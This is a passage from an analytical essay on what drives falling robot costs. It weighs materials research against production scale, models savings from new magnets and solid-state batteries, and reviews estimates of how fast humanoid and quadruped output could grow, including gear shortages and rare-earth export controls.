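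By a rough recount, gains in charge stored per gram and the material-price savings that the study attributes to research, such as replacing some of the cobalt with cheaper metals, together account for about a quarter of the total fall in cost. The rest of the materials-science share came largely from packing and using the materials better. The quarter is only approximate because the study was not designed to separate these two kinds of gains.

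The study also covers only high-energy 18650 cells and ends in 2015, so it misses most of the boom in electric cars. It leaves out the price of lithium iron phosphate, a cheaper but heavier chemistry that has since spread widely. The contribution of factory size and related costs could be anywhere from 1 to 26 percent. The researchers tried other ways of dividing the price decline among its causes, and research still came first in nearly all of them.

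The solar study has no separate figure for materials research. Its 59 percent comes mostly from more efficient cells, larger wafers and less wasted silicon. The study covers only crystalline silicon modules, which already dominated the industry in 1980, so their cost fell by 96 percent without a change in the main material. Research is therefore not the same as discovering a new substance.

The choice of equation also greatly affects how much of the fall is attributed to scale rather than research. Kavlak and colleagues attribute 8 percent of the fall between 1980 and 2001 to larger factories. An earlier study by Gregory Nemet put the figure at 46 percent for the same period, because Nemet assumed that all costs depend on factory size, while Kavlak and colleagues exclude materials.

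Research also depends partly on sales, because companies pay for much of it in the expectation that the market will grow. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that if half of the solar research was private, policies that expanded the market accounted for about 60 percent of the fall in cost, through private research, larger factories and learning by doing. So the shares in the table do not show what would have happened if the market had stayed small and research had continued.

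### How the starting date changes the answer

Kavlak and colleagues also calculated the shares separately for two periods. Larger factories explain 8 percent of the fall in solar costs before 2001, but 36 percent of the fall from 2001 to 2012. The share from higher efficiency fell from 24 to 12 percent, and the share from cheaper silicon fell from 18 to 3 percent. By 2012 a typical plant produced about 1,000 megawatts of modules a year, compared with 13 in 2001 and one in 1980.

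This shift is hard to see in the figures for the whole period, because the method divides up the total fall in dollars. Costs fell by $25 per watt before 2001 and by only $3 afterwards, so the early years largely determine the overall shares. But the later fall still removed almost three-quarters of the cost that remained in 2001.

The choice of starting year matters even more for robots. Materials deserve a great deal of credit for the fall in prices since 1980, when a designer had to choose between weak magnets and expensive ones and could not buy a lithium-ion cell at all. They deserve little credit for the fall since 2020. In that year, Boston Dynamics' Spot cost more than seven times as much as Unitree's A1. Spot is more capable, but both companies could buy the same kinds of magnets and cells, so access to a new material does not explain the price difference.

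Unitree's accounts suggest that cheaper magnets explain little of the fall in its unit cost since 2022. If the 2.4 million yuan it paid its magnet supplier that year covered all the magnets in the 2,403 quadrupeds it sold, they cost about 1,000 yuan per robot. Unit cost then fell by about 10,200 yuan by September 2025, so even free magnets would explain only about a tenth of the drop. Unitree may also have bought magnets elsewhere, but its total spending on them would have to be several times larger for magnets to explain most of the drop.

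Batteries also contributed little. Unitree spent roughly 5,300 yuan on electrical parts, including batteries, for each robot it sold in 2022, and 6,200 yuan in 2025. The increase probably reflects the larger battery packs in humanoids, and some of the parts were for stock or other products. Still, if cheaper batteries had driven the fall in robot costs, this figure should have gone down.

Discoveries have also had little to do with recent changes in battery prices. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes that year's 8 percent drop to excess factory capacity, fierce competition and the continuing move to lithium iron phosphate. That move is a change of material, but the chemistry dates from the 1990s, and its extra weight makes it less attractive for a walking robot. The whole drop amounts to about $3 for a 300 watt-hour pack.

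The discoveries can still be important, because a cost-change calculation attributes none of the change to anything that stays the same throughout the period, however essential it is. In *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, the solar researcher Martin Green (2019) makes a related objection to the study by Kavlak and colleagues. He argues that their approach overlooks chance interactions between people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive.

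Green's objection concerns what had to happen before a technology could become cheap, but a forecast depends on what is still changing. Neodymium magnets and lithium-ion cells will remain available, so a forecaster does not have to predict their discovery. If a series of new materials had been lowering robot prices, the forecast would depend on that series continuing, but the record since 2020 shows no sign of one.

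The long delay between the discovery and cheap robots supports the same conclusion. Neodymium magnets were in mass production by about 1985, but Katz did not publish his low-cost actuator until the 2010s. During those thirty years, other industries made compact motors cheaper, and someone had to notice that a motor made for a toy aircraft would work in a robot's leg.

### Who paid for the volume?

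A defender of scale can reply that the magnets and cells in robots are cheap because other industries needed them at scale. Sales of phones, laptops, drones and electric cars paid for the factories, and robot makers later bought what those factories made. Kobe University lists air conditioners, computers, electric vehicles and smartphones among the products that use neodymium magnets.

Demand from robots was certainly too small to account for the volume of battery production. At 300 watt-hours each, the 23,037 quadrupeds that Unitree sold in 2025 needed about 7 megawatt-hours of cells, as much as 115 electric cars with 60 kilowatt-hour packs. Even if the average robot carried five times as much, the total would match fewer than 600 cars, and no battery maker built a factory to supply so little.

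Manufacturing scale explains only part of the fall in prices. In the battery study, economies of scale account for 30 percent of the cost decline and research for 54 percent. High production volumes also depended on the discoveries. Phone and laptop makers bought lithium-ion cells by the million because the cells were light, and motor makers probably could not have used samarium-cobalt magnets on the same scale as iron-based ones, because cobalt is much scarcer than iron. Each discovery led to a product worth making in large numbers, and sales of that product then paid for further research and larger factories.

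The reply does show that a robot maker's own output is a poor guide to the cost of these parts. Similarly, until the mid-2000s, solar manufacturers mostly used silicon wafers that chip makers had rejected, and they benefited from the chip industry's methods of growing and slicing crystals. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that developments outside the solar industry contributed at most about 23 percent of the fall in module costs between 1980 and 2012. No one has made the same calculation for robots, but the share is probably higher because so many robot parts come from other industries.

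Depending on other industries can also raise robot makers' costs. *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* (陆, 2026) attributes the higher battery prices of 2026 partly to unexpectedly strong demand for electricity storage, which made some cells scarce, and partly to more expensive raw materials. Robot makers had no influence on either. BloombergNEF expects prices to fall again in 2027.

Solar manufacturers' demand for silicon overtook the chip industry's around 2006, and the price surged until silicon producers built more plants. Robot makers' demand for batteries is still far below that of other industries.

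## How much could a new material still save?

A cheaper material can lower the cost of a robot by no more than the cost of the part it goes into. For a humanoid's battery, that is 5 to 10 percent of the parts bill, according to McKinsey. Higher output also lowers costs, so a forecaster can express a material's saving as the number of months of output growth that would save the same amount.

### Savings in months of growth

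Suppose each doubling of cumulative output lowers unit cost by 15 percent, the central estimate for Unitree's quadrupeds. Suppose also that cumulative output doubles every ten months, roughly the pace of Unitree's quadruped sales in 2023 and 2024. If a material saves a fraction s of the cost, growth would save as much in

months = 10 × ln(1 − s) / ln(1 − 0.15)

If a battery makes up 5 percent of the parts bill and its price halves, the bill falls by 2.5 percent, which is worth 1.6 months. The table also gives results for a saving of 24 percent per doubling, the highest estimate from Unitree's accounts.

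| Improvement | Saving on the parts bill | Months of growth at 15% per doubling | Months at 24% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery costs half as much | 2.5–5% | 1.6–3.2 | 0.9–1.9 |
| Battery is free | 5–10% | 3.2–6.5 | 1.9–3.8 |
| Frame costs half as much | 2.5–5% | 1.6–3.2 | 0.9–1.9 |
| Actuators cost 30% less | 12–18% | 7.9–12.2 | 4.7–7.2 |
| Half-price battery and frame, and 30% cheaper actuators | 17–28% | 11.5–20.2 | 6.8–12.0 |

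The battery figures are probably too high for a cheap humanoid. Most humanoids carry less than 2 kilowatt-hours, according to the research firm TrendForce, quoted in EMSNow's *Humanoid Robots Move Toward Commercialization*. At the 2026 average of $117 per kilowatt-hour, a 2 kWh pack costs $234. A robot maker pays more than the average, but even at twice that price, halving the pack's cost would save $234 on a robot that costs Unitree about $9,000 to build, a saving worth 1.6 months. BloombergNEF had forecast a 2026 average of $105, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025), which would make a 2 kWh pack $24 cheaper.

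The actuator row also overstates the likely saving, because a new material would rarely make a whole actuator 30 percent cheaper. Magnets are the obvious target, but they probably made up only about 4.5 percent of the unit cost of a Unitree quadruped in 2022. Even free magnets would have been worth less than three months of falling prices. To save more, a material would have to let designers use smaller motors or simpler gears.

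Some savings are also counted twice, because the 15 percent already includes savings from better materials in purchased parts. Only an unusually large improvement would add to that figure.

A new material is worth more if output grows slowly. If output doubled every twenty months, every figure in the table would double. If output stopped growing, waiting would never produce the same saving as the material.

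Materials would also matter more once robots are very cheap. Suppose a $9,000 robot contains $1,800 of batteries and computing, including a $600 battery, and the cost of these parts stays fixed. Halving the battery's price today would save $300, which growth would save in 2.6 months. After ten doublings, the rest of the robot would cost about $1,400, down from $7,200, and growth would need about 15 months to save another $300. But ten doublings would take more than eight years at this pace, and batteries would probably get cheaper by then.

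### Running time

A new material might make robots more useful without making them cheaper. Suppose a state wants one robot on duty at a checkpoint at all times. A robot that runs for 2 hours and charges for 1.5 is on duty for 2 hours out of every 3.5, so the checkpoint needs 1.75 robots on average. In general,

robots per post = 1 + charging time / running time

If a better battery doubled the running time to 4 hours and charging still took 1.5, the post would need only 1.375 robots, and the state would save 21 percent. Growth in production would save as much in 15 months if each doubling cut prices by 15 percent, or in 9 months if each cut them by 24 percent. This is the strongest argument for waiting for a new battery, since the longer running time would save several times as much as a lower battery price.

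The gain is smaller if the state is short of robots rather than money. If output doubles every ten months, cutting the requirement by 21 percent brings the date forward by only 3.5 months.

The example also assumes that a battery holding twice as much energy charges in the same time. That would require a charger with twice the power and cells that can accept it. With the old charger, charging would take 3 hours and the post would still need 1.75 robots. An ordinary battery that charged in 45 minutes would reduce that to 1.375 without any new chemistry, and many electric cars already charge that quickly.

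Battery swapping saves even more. According to TrendForce, the batteries of two humanoids, Agility Robotics' Digit and Apptronik's Apollo, can be changed without a restart. UBTech's Walker changes its own batteries, according to Bezold and colleagues. With swapping, the post needs 1.75 battery packs but only about one robot. The spare packs add 4 to 8 percent to the cost of the robot, while spare robots would add 75 percent. Leaving aside the cost of the swapping equipment, the state saves about 40 percent, which is as much as about 30 months of growth would save and twice as much as the longer running time saves.

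Once a state can swap batteries, a longer-lasting battery adds little. Doubling the running time would halve the number of spare packs needed, which is worth one or two months if the new packs cost no more than the old. It would also halve the number of trips to the swapping station. If each trip took 15 minutes, the number of robots needed per post would fall from 1.125 to 1.063, which is worth another 3.5 months.

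Bezold and colleagues are less optimistic about battery swapping. They call it economically challenging in factories, where downtime is expensive, and consider better batteries essential for humanoids. Swapping would also be awkward for robots following a crowd across a city, which would need many stations or a van full of charged packs. A new battery would therefore be more useful to a state that wanted robots to follow crowds than to one that wanted them at fixed checkpoints.

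### Service life

Robots also have to be replaced as they wear out. If they lasted twice as long, the state would need to buy half as many each year to keep the same number in service. This would save more than any other improvement considered here. Production growth would take 43 months to save as much if each doubling cut prices by 15 percent, or 25 months if each cut them by 24 percent.

Robot joints still have plenty of room for improvement. When Bezold and colleagues tested humanoids, the joints wore out, overheated and lost precision. The flexible metal cup in a strain-wave reducer can fail from fatigue under continuous heavy loads, and bearings also limit a joint's life.

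As with batteries, though, the state can replace the part that fails. If the joints last two years and everything else lasts four, a state that makes no repairs buys two robots every four years. If it instead replaces all the actuators once, it spends the price of 1.4 to 1.6 robots. Replacing only the gears and bearings may be much cheaper. In the larger actuator of the Berkeley humanoid, the bearings and printed parts cost $27 out of $188. At that share, a full set would cost roughly 6 to 9 percent of the price of a robot, plus labour.

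The value of a longer-lasting joint material depends on which repair it prevents. It is worth 21 to 29 months if the robot would otherwise need a complete set of actuators, but only 3 to 5 months if new gears and bearings would be enough. Humanoids have not been on sale long enough to show which repair is typical. More durable actuators already exist but are expensive, so the obstacle is partly cost, which larger output could reduce.

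Batteries wear out as well. A robot that constantly alternates between 2 hours of work and 1.5 hours of charging goes through about 2,500 charge cycles a year. Popa (2026) reports in *China wants solid-state batteries in use by 2030* that the Chinese government's battery plan for 2026 to 2030 includes a target of 15,000 cycles for lithium cells, enough for six years of such use. If an ordinary pack lasted one year, a robot kept for six years would need five replacements, costing 25 to 50 percent of its original parts bill. Avoiding them would be worth 14 to 25 months. For a robot that wears out after two years, the figure is 3 to 6 months.

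### Which candidates are new?

Several of the materials that engineers propose for robots are already on sale for other uses.

| Candidate | New or known | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Iron-nitride magnets | New material | Pilot production, with a larger plant under construction |
| Manganese-bismuth magnets | New material | Motor design study |
| All-solid-state batteries | New battery chemistry | Small-scale production |
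| Semi-solid batteries, which keep some liquid | Recently commercialised | On sale |
| PEEK, magnesium and titanium parts | Known materials, newly applied | On sale |
| Fibre-composite frames | Known material, newly applied | On sale |

### Magnets without rare earths

Iron nitride is the most advanced of the new magnets. Its ingredients are cheap, and when fully magnetised it is stronger than neodymium magnets, but it is hard to keep magnetised. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing α''-Fe16N2 as permanent magnet via alloying*, explain that its magnetisation is so strong that it tends to demagnetise itself. They calculated the effect of replacing one in every 16 iron atoms with each of 27 other metals. All 27 weakened the magnetisation, but eight maintained or improved the material's preference for a single magnetic direction, which helps it resist demagnetisation. Cobalt, molybdenum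 and tungsten looked most promising. These are computer predictions, and the alloys still have to be made.

Iron nitride magnets made in the laboratory are still much weaker than theory predicts. In *Iron nitride Fe16N2*, Dirba, Gassmann and colleagues report solid samples with an energy product, a standard measure of a magnet's strength, of 28 kilojoules per cubic metre. A neodymium magnet with a remanence of 1.3 tesla can reach about 336, and a ferrite magnet with 0.4 tesla about 32. The samples were slightly weaker than ordinary ferrite, partly because the particles' surfaces had oxidised. When heated, iron nitride also breaks down before it reaches 200°C, so manufacturers cannot press and bake it at high temperature as they do neodymium magnets. Dirba and colleagues list high production costs as another remaining problem, although the ingredients are cheap.

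The American company Niron Magnetics is much further along, by its own account. A specialist quoted in E-Mobility Engineering's *Freedom from rare earth magnets?* expects a practical iron-nitride magnet to have a remanence of 1 to 1.5 tesla. The same article describes a motor design for a Toyota Prius that would be 10 to 15 percent shorter than one with neodymium magnets. Niron and the motor company Bimotal showed prototype motors for vehicles and robot actuators in January 2026, according to S&P Global's *CES 2026*. Niron Magnetics' *News & Press* announces the first loudspeakers with its magnets in June and a joint display of motors for military actuators in October. A loudspeaker is an easier application than a robot's leg, where the motor's coils can produce a strong field that opposes the magnets.

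Niron's pilot plant can make 5 tonnes of magnets a year. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering reported that a new plant would make 1,500 tonnes a year by 2026. According to Argus Media's *Niron secures $150mn loan for RE-free magnet plant* (2026), production is now due to start in early 2027 and construction of a second, 10,000-tonne plant in 2028. The delay is short for a new industrial process, and the steel frame of the 1,500-tonne plant went up in September 2026. Either Niron has solved problems that the German researchers have not, or its first magnets will go mainly into less demanding products.

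Even if the plant succeeds, cheaper magnets could save only a few percent of a robot's cost. Niron's main selling point is that its customers would depend less on China, which processes about 90 percent of the world's magnets. Chinese robot makers have little reason to pay for that independence.

Manganese-bismuth magnets could save more, but they make the motor larger and heavier. *Niron Magnetics*, a web page that collects news about rare-earth-free magnets, summarises an IEEE Spectrum article about a motor designed around them. This motor would produce the same torque as a neodymium motor at 32 percent lower cost, but take up 60 percent more space and weigh 65 percent more. In the Berkeley robot, the motor accounts for $129 of the $188 actuator, so the same percentage saving would cut the actuator's cost by about 22 percent. For a humanoid with McKinsey's cost shares, that would be worth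 6 to 9 months of growth. But heavier motors would require a stronger frame, a larger battery and still more torque, which could easily cancel the saving. The design makes more sense for a pump or a fan, because neither has to carry its own motor.

Computer searches continue to suggest other compounds. *Data-driven high-throughput search for the accelerated discovery of rare-earth-free permanent magnets* (2025) lists an iron-nickel compound with a theoretical energy product of 681 kilojoules per cubic metre, about twice that of neodymium magnets, but it would lose its magnetisation easily. The candidates that resist demagnetisation best have theoretical energy products of only 118 to 129. The search did not cover how hard it would be to make useful magnets from any of them. Even iron nitride, which researchers have studied for decades, remains difficult to produce in bulk as a pure compound.

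### Lighter frames

Robot makers can already buy PEEK, magnesium and titanium. Whether they should depends on price and on how easily their suppliers can shape these materials. Bezold and colleagues say magnesium and titanium make a humanoid's frame more expensive. They expect fibre composites, plastics and larger production runs to make it cheaper, because much of a frame's cost comes from machining complicated aluminium parts.

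A lighter frame can also make the actuators cheaper, because lighter limbs need less torque. If actuator cost rose in proportion to the robot's weight, making the whole robot 10 percent lighter would cut the parts bill by 4 to 6 percent, as much as 2.5 to 4 months of growth would. That proportionality is a generous assumption, because a slightly smaller motor still needs an encoder, circuit board and bearings. A lighter material also has to cost less than it saves. PEEK is expensive, so it makes most sense far out on the limbs, where saving a little weight reduces torque the most.

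### Solid-state batteries

Solid-state batteries are closer to use in robots than any of the new magnets. XPENG, a Chinese electric-car maker, has completed small-scale production of one for its IRON humanoid, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Starts Small-Scale Production of Solid-State Battery for Humanoid Robots* (2026). A company vice-president said it is about 30 percent lighter than a conventional lithium battery and has about 30 percent more capacity. If both figures apply to the same pack, it stores about 86 percent more energy per kilogram. In September XPENG (2026) opened its production lines for IRON. It plans mass production for the end of 2026 and deliveries for 2027. The first robots will give tours, help shoppers and accompany patrols on the company's own premises.

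Other companies' cells make XPENG's improvement plausible. QuantumScape reports up to 301 watt-hours per kilogram and Factorial Energy up to 391, compared with a ceiling of about 250 for typical lithium-ion cells (Pasternack 2026, *Solid-state batteries have been just around the corner for decades*). CATL, the world's largest battery maker, has reached cells of 20 ampere-hours and is aiming for 500 watt-hours per kilogram (Johnson 2026, *CATL pushes ahead with 20 Ah solid-state EV batteries*). At a typical 3.7 volts, 27 such cells would hold the 2 kWh that a humanoid needs.

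But the industry has a poor record of keeping its promises. QuantumScape has worked on the technology for 15 years and lost more than $3.9 billion. Companies also use the term "solid-state" loosely. Pasternack describes a Finnish start-up, Donut Lab, that announced a solid-state cell with about twice the usual energy density. In June 2026 a battery researcher and outside experts presented evidence that it was a lithium-ion cell with liquid inside. TrendForce says IRON and two other Chinese humanoids, GAC's GoMate and EngineAI's T800, use solid-state batteries and run for more than four hours, but it does not say how much liquid their cells contain.

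CATL's own chairman, Robin Zeng, told a conference in June 2026 that solid-state battery technology was at level 4 on a scale where mass production becomes feasible at level 9, according to Gasgoo's *Solid-state battery tech at Level 4 now, Level 9 for mass production* (2026). Popa reports that Zeng thinks there is very little chance of a million cars using all-solid-state batteries before 2030, the year by which the Chinese government wants the first large-scale use.

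Robots could adopt solid-state batteries earlier than cars, because they need far fewer and smaller cells. Popa cites LG Energy Solution's view that manufacturers struggle with large cells, and that phones will have solid-state batteries a decade before cars. The Taiwanese company ProLogium already makes about half a gigawatt-hour of solid-state packs a year. That is tiny for the car industry but enough for about 250,000 humanoids with 2 kWh each, five times the 50,000 or so that TrendForce expected manufacturers to ship in 2026.

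For now, all-solid-state batteries make a robot more expensive. Gasgoo's *How Far Away Is the "Affordable Era" for All-Solid-State Batteries?* gives a price of 1.6 to 2.2 yuan per watt-hour for all-solid-state cells, compared with 0.39 to 0.5 for lithium iron phosphate. On a 2 kWh pack, the difference is 2,200 to 3,600 yuan, or about 4 to 6 percent of what Unitree spent on an average humanoid in 2025. Most humanoids use nickel-based cells, which cost more than lithium iron phosphate, so the real difference is probably a little smaller.

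The extra cost of solid-state cells could still be worth paying where robots have to stop and charge. With 30 percent more running time and the same charging time, the number of robots needed per post would fall from 1.75 to 1.58. After the cost of the cells, the state would save 5 to 7 percent, about as much as it would save from three or four months of growth. Where it can swap batteries instead, the solid-state pack would probably cost more than it saved.

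## How fast could output grow with existing materials?

Most of the new materials in development would save only as much money as a few months of growth in output, provided that output keeps doubling about every ten months. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) investigated how long such growth could last and what would slow it. They considered only existing types of robots, which human workers build from parts already on the market. They estimate that, without any new materials, factories could be making millions of humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if demand suddenly jumped.

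### Output so far

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Time for annual output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If these trends continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids and 24 million quadrupeds by 2031. Denain and Rivière distrust the humanoid figure because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers also want humanoids for research or publicity, and that demand is weak evidence of how many a factory or warehouse would buy. The trend still deserves some weight because suppliers have hardly begun to invest in automated production lines.

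The quadruped trend is more reliable because output is larger and many buyers use the robots for inspection and security. The study's estimate of world output, 81,000 quadrupeds, is less certain. The study puts Unitree's market share at about 40 percent, but the 23,037 quadrupeds in Unitree's 2025 accounts are only 28 percent of that total. If the share is right, world output was closer to 58,000. The growth rate fits Unitree's accounts well, as its annual quadruped sales doubled about every 11 months between 2022 and 2025.

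Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. In the third quarter the firm counted more than 16,000, about as many as in all of 2025, according to ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026). The third-quarter count is 45 percent above the quarterly average for the first half, which implies a doubling time of about eight months.

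One quarter is weak evidence of a slowdown. More than half of the increase came from UBTech, whose market share implies about 3,200 humanoids in the quarter, compared with about 1,000 in the previous six months. But Denain and Rivière expected growth to slow. They assume that by the end of 2027 output will be 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling every nine months. Output would reach 200,000 a year by then if it doubled every ten months from its third-quarter level.

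The highest count of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026 is about twice the lowest, a difference of roughly six months' growth. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives one estimate of 19,100 worldwide and another of more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) quotes an industry committee's count of over 40,000 from China.

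Demand is also uncertain. More than 60 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half went to shows, research and the collection of training data, while 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses. In the third quarter, most of the increase went to parks, shops and other public places, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Those robots serve customers, but many could be there mainly to attract attention.

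### If demand suddenly jumped

If software improved enough for robots to do most manual work, buyers would want far more robots than factories could make. To estimate how quickly output might grow, Denain and Rivière looked at products for which war had caused a similar jump in demand.

| Product | Annual growth factor before | Annual growth factor after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
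| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small camera-guided drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The range of 1.4 to 2.2 excludes the fastest and slowest cases. The rubber industry started from almost nothing and still needed four years to build up. For quadrupeds, this range shortens the doubling time from 10 months to between 5 and 8 months.

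In the main scenario, the jump comes at the end of 2027, when the world is making 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 quadrupeds a year. Three years of growth at wartime rates would raise annual output to 10–30 million humanoids and 15–60 million quadrupeds. Actual growth could be faster, because robots that replaced human labour might attract more money than any wartime programme, or slower, because wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made.

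### Factories

Tesla's car plant in Shanghai took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China would take six to nine months with unlimited money, instead of the usual 10 to 12. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, though American carmakers have converted existing plants in six to ten months.

The study estimates floor space from a factory belonging to the American company Agility Robotics. The factory covers about 6,500 square metres and makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year, with a target of 10,000. The study discounts that target to 6,000, which gives about 0.9 robots per square metre per year, close to the figure for car plants. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would need about 10 million square metres.

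A factory that UBTech opened in Liuzhou, in southern China, on 12 September 2026 provides a check on the study's estimate. It covers 14,000 square metres and can make 10,000 industrial humanoids a year, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). That is about 0.7 robots per square metre a year. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) also gives a rate of one robot every ten minutes. At that rate, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours, or about 210 days with one eight-hour shift a day. A second shift would raise annual output to about 1.4 robots per square metre, so the estimate looks reasonable. However, both plants' figures are planned capacity, and neither plant has yet shown it can sustain such output.

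For now, UBTech seems to be limited more by orders than by factory space. Counterpoint Research reports that the company aims to ship 5,000 of its main industrial model in 2026, half of what the new plant could make in a year.

Staffing a much larger industry also looks manageable. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff. The factory estimate, which is based on battery and car plants, may be too low, because scaling up the 500 staff Agility plans for its factory to the same output gives about 800,000. Even that would be a small share of China's industrial workforce, which is well over a hundred million.

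### Why gears run short first

The study also compares the world's annual output of each part with the number one robot needs. The results are upper limits, because robot makers would have to buy the entire supply to reach them.

| Part | Humanoids a year | Quadrupeds a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | – |
| Strain-wave reducers | 1 million | 1.5 million |
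| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | – |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 7.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 10 million |

Reducers set the lowest limit on output. The study's typical humanoid has six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones, which use an off-centre disc rolling inside a ring of pins and can take heavy loads. Factories make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers each year, and each supply is enough for 500,000 robots. Cameras, ordinary bearings, batteries and wiring are so plentiful that robot output could grow tenfold or even a hundredfold without exhausting them.

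The shortage is in machining capacity. Suppliers already know how to make the three kinds of reducer and produce some 17 million a year. The parts must be accurate to a few micrometres, which is demanding but far easier than making computer chips and does not require a clean room. According to McKinsey, a supplier must invest in dedicated tools and measuring equipment, then complete a long period of testing before customers accept the product.

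McKinsey considers strain-wave reducers the harder type to make in larger numbers, because few companies make them and the tolerances are tighter. More machine tools and more trained suppliers would relieve a shortage of either type. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current expansion plans. If demand jumped, they think it could grow ten- to thirtyfold.

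The limit for quadrupeds is probably too low for cheap models. A Go2 has twelve planetary reducers. If every quadruped had as many, the 81,000 quadrupeds of 2025 would have used nearly a third of the counted world supply. More likely, the count leaves out many of the simple low-ratio gears that Unitree assembles itself. Dexterous hands could lower the limit for humanoids. McKinsey counts 28 actuators in the body of Tesla's Optimus humanoid and another 50 in its hands. If every hand actuator needed a strain-wave reducer, current supply would be enough for only about 190,000 such robots a year.

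### Estimates for 2030

When Denain and Rivière combine the limits on factories and parts, their estimates of the annual rate of humanoid production at the end of 2030 are lower than the wartime comparison suggests.

| | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
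| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The estimates assume the jump in demand at the end of 2027, unlimited money, and ordinary human engineers and managers. Building factories would take up much of 2028, leaving about two years of fast growth for humanoids. The study excludes help from robots in building more robots.

The "clearly achievable" range for humanoids requires no faster growth than the trend. If output reached 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 and kept doubling every nine months, it would reach 3.2 million three years later without any jump in demand. The jump matters more for the higher ranges, because it would give reducer makers a reason to expand early.

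Market researchers expect much less. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts 510,000 humanoids in 2030, and TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) forecasts 500,000. The research firm Omdia expects more than a million a year by the early 2030s, according to Fortune (2026). These are forecasts of what people will buy. IDC's figure implies that sales will double about once a year, which is slower growth than at any point so far. That forecast could prove right if humanoids are still used mostly for entertainment and research.

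### Magnets and export controls

McKinsey puts magnets in its highest risk category, though Denain and Rivière do not single them out as a limit on production. China dominates magnet production and has restricted exports since April 2025. This is the only supply problem that a new material could ease fairly directly.

Under China's April 2025 rules, exporters need a licence for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. Small amounts of these two help a neodymium magnet stay magnetised when it gets hot, as it does in a heavily loaded joint. In October 2025 China announced much wider controls, which covered five more elements. They also covered foreign products with even trace Chinese content (Baskaran, 2025, *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*).

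China paused the October rules a month later, after a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April rules remain in force, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports.

The effect depends on the buyer's country. China's total magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, while it held back supplies to the United States and placed new restrictions on Japan (Hsiao, *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, 2026). In August the United States received 512 tonnes, 13 percent less than a year earlier (MiningMX, *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit*, 2026). Japan received about 212 tonnes, down 17 percent, after a 52 percent fall in July (China Economic Review, *Japan's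 rare earth imports see continued decline as China's trade limits continue*, 2026). Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026) reports that in October a Chinese official offered to keep easing approvals for Europe, but asked in return for help with export licences for Chinese firms.

Robot makers need little of this material. If a full-size humanoid contained 3 kg of magnets, that month's American imports would be enough for 170,000 robots. Tesla and its American rival Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025. They risk getting a licence for the right grade of magnet late or not at all. According to McKinsey, Elon Musk has said that magnet supply affected Optimus production.

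An iron-nitride magnet would remove that risk if it performed well enough. At 3 kg per robot, the 1,500-tonne plant that Niron Magnetics is building could supply 500,000 humanoids a year. Companies outside China can also design cooler-running motors that need no dysprosium or terbium, since neodymium itself is on neither list. Other countries can also build rare-earth refineries using known methods.

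The controls have little effect on total robot output, because Chinese companies made at least 95 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. They mainly affect which countries can build their own robots.

### Robots that build robots

Output could grow much faster if AI took over the work of building robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), an exploratory research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes three stages in which this might happen, only the last of which requires physical technology that does not yet exist.

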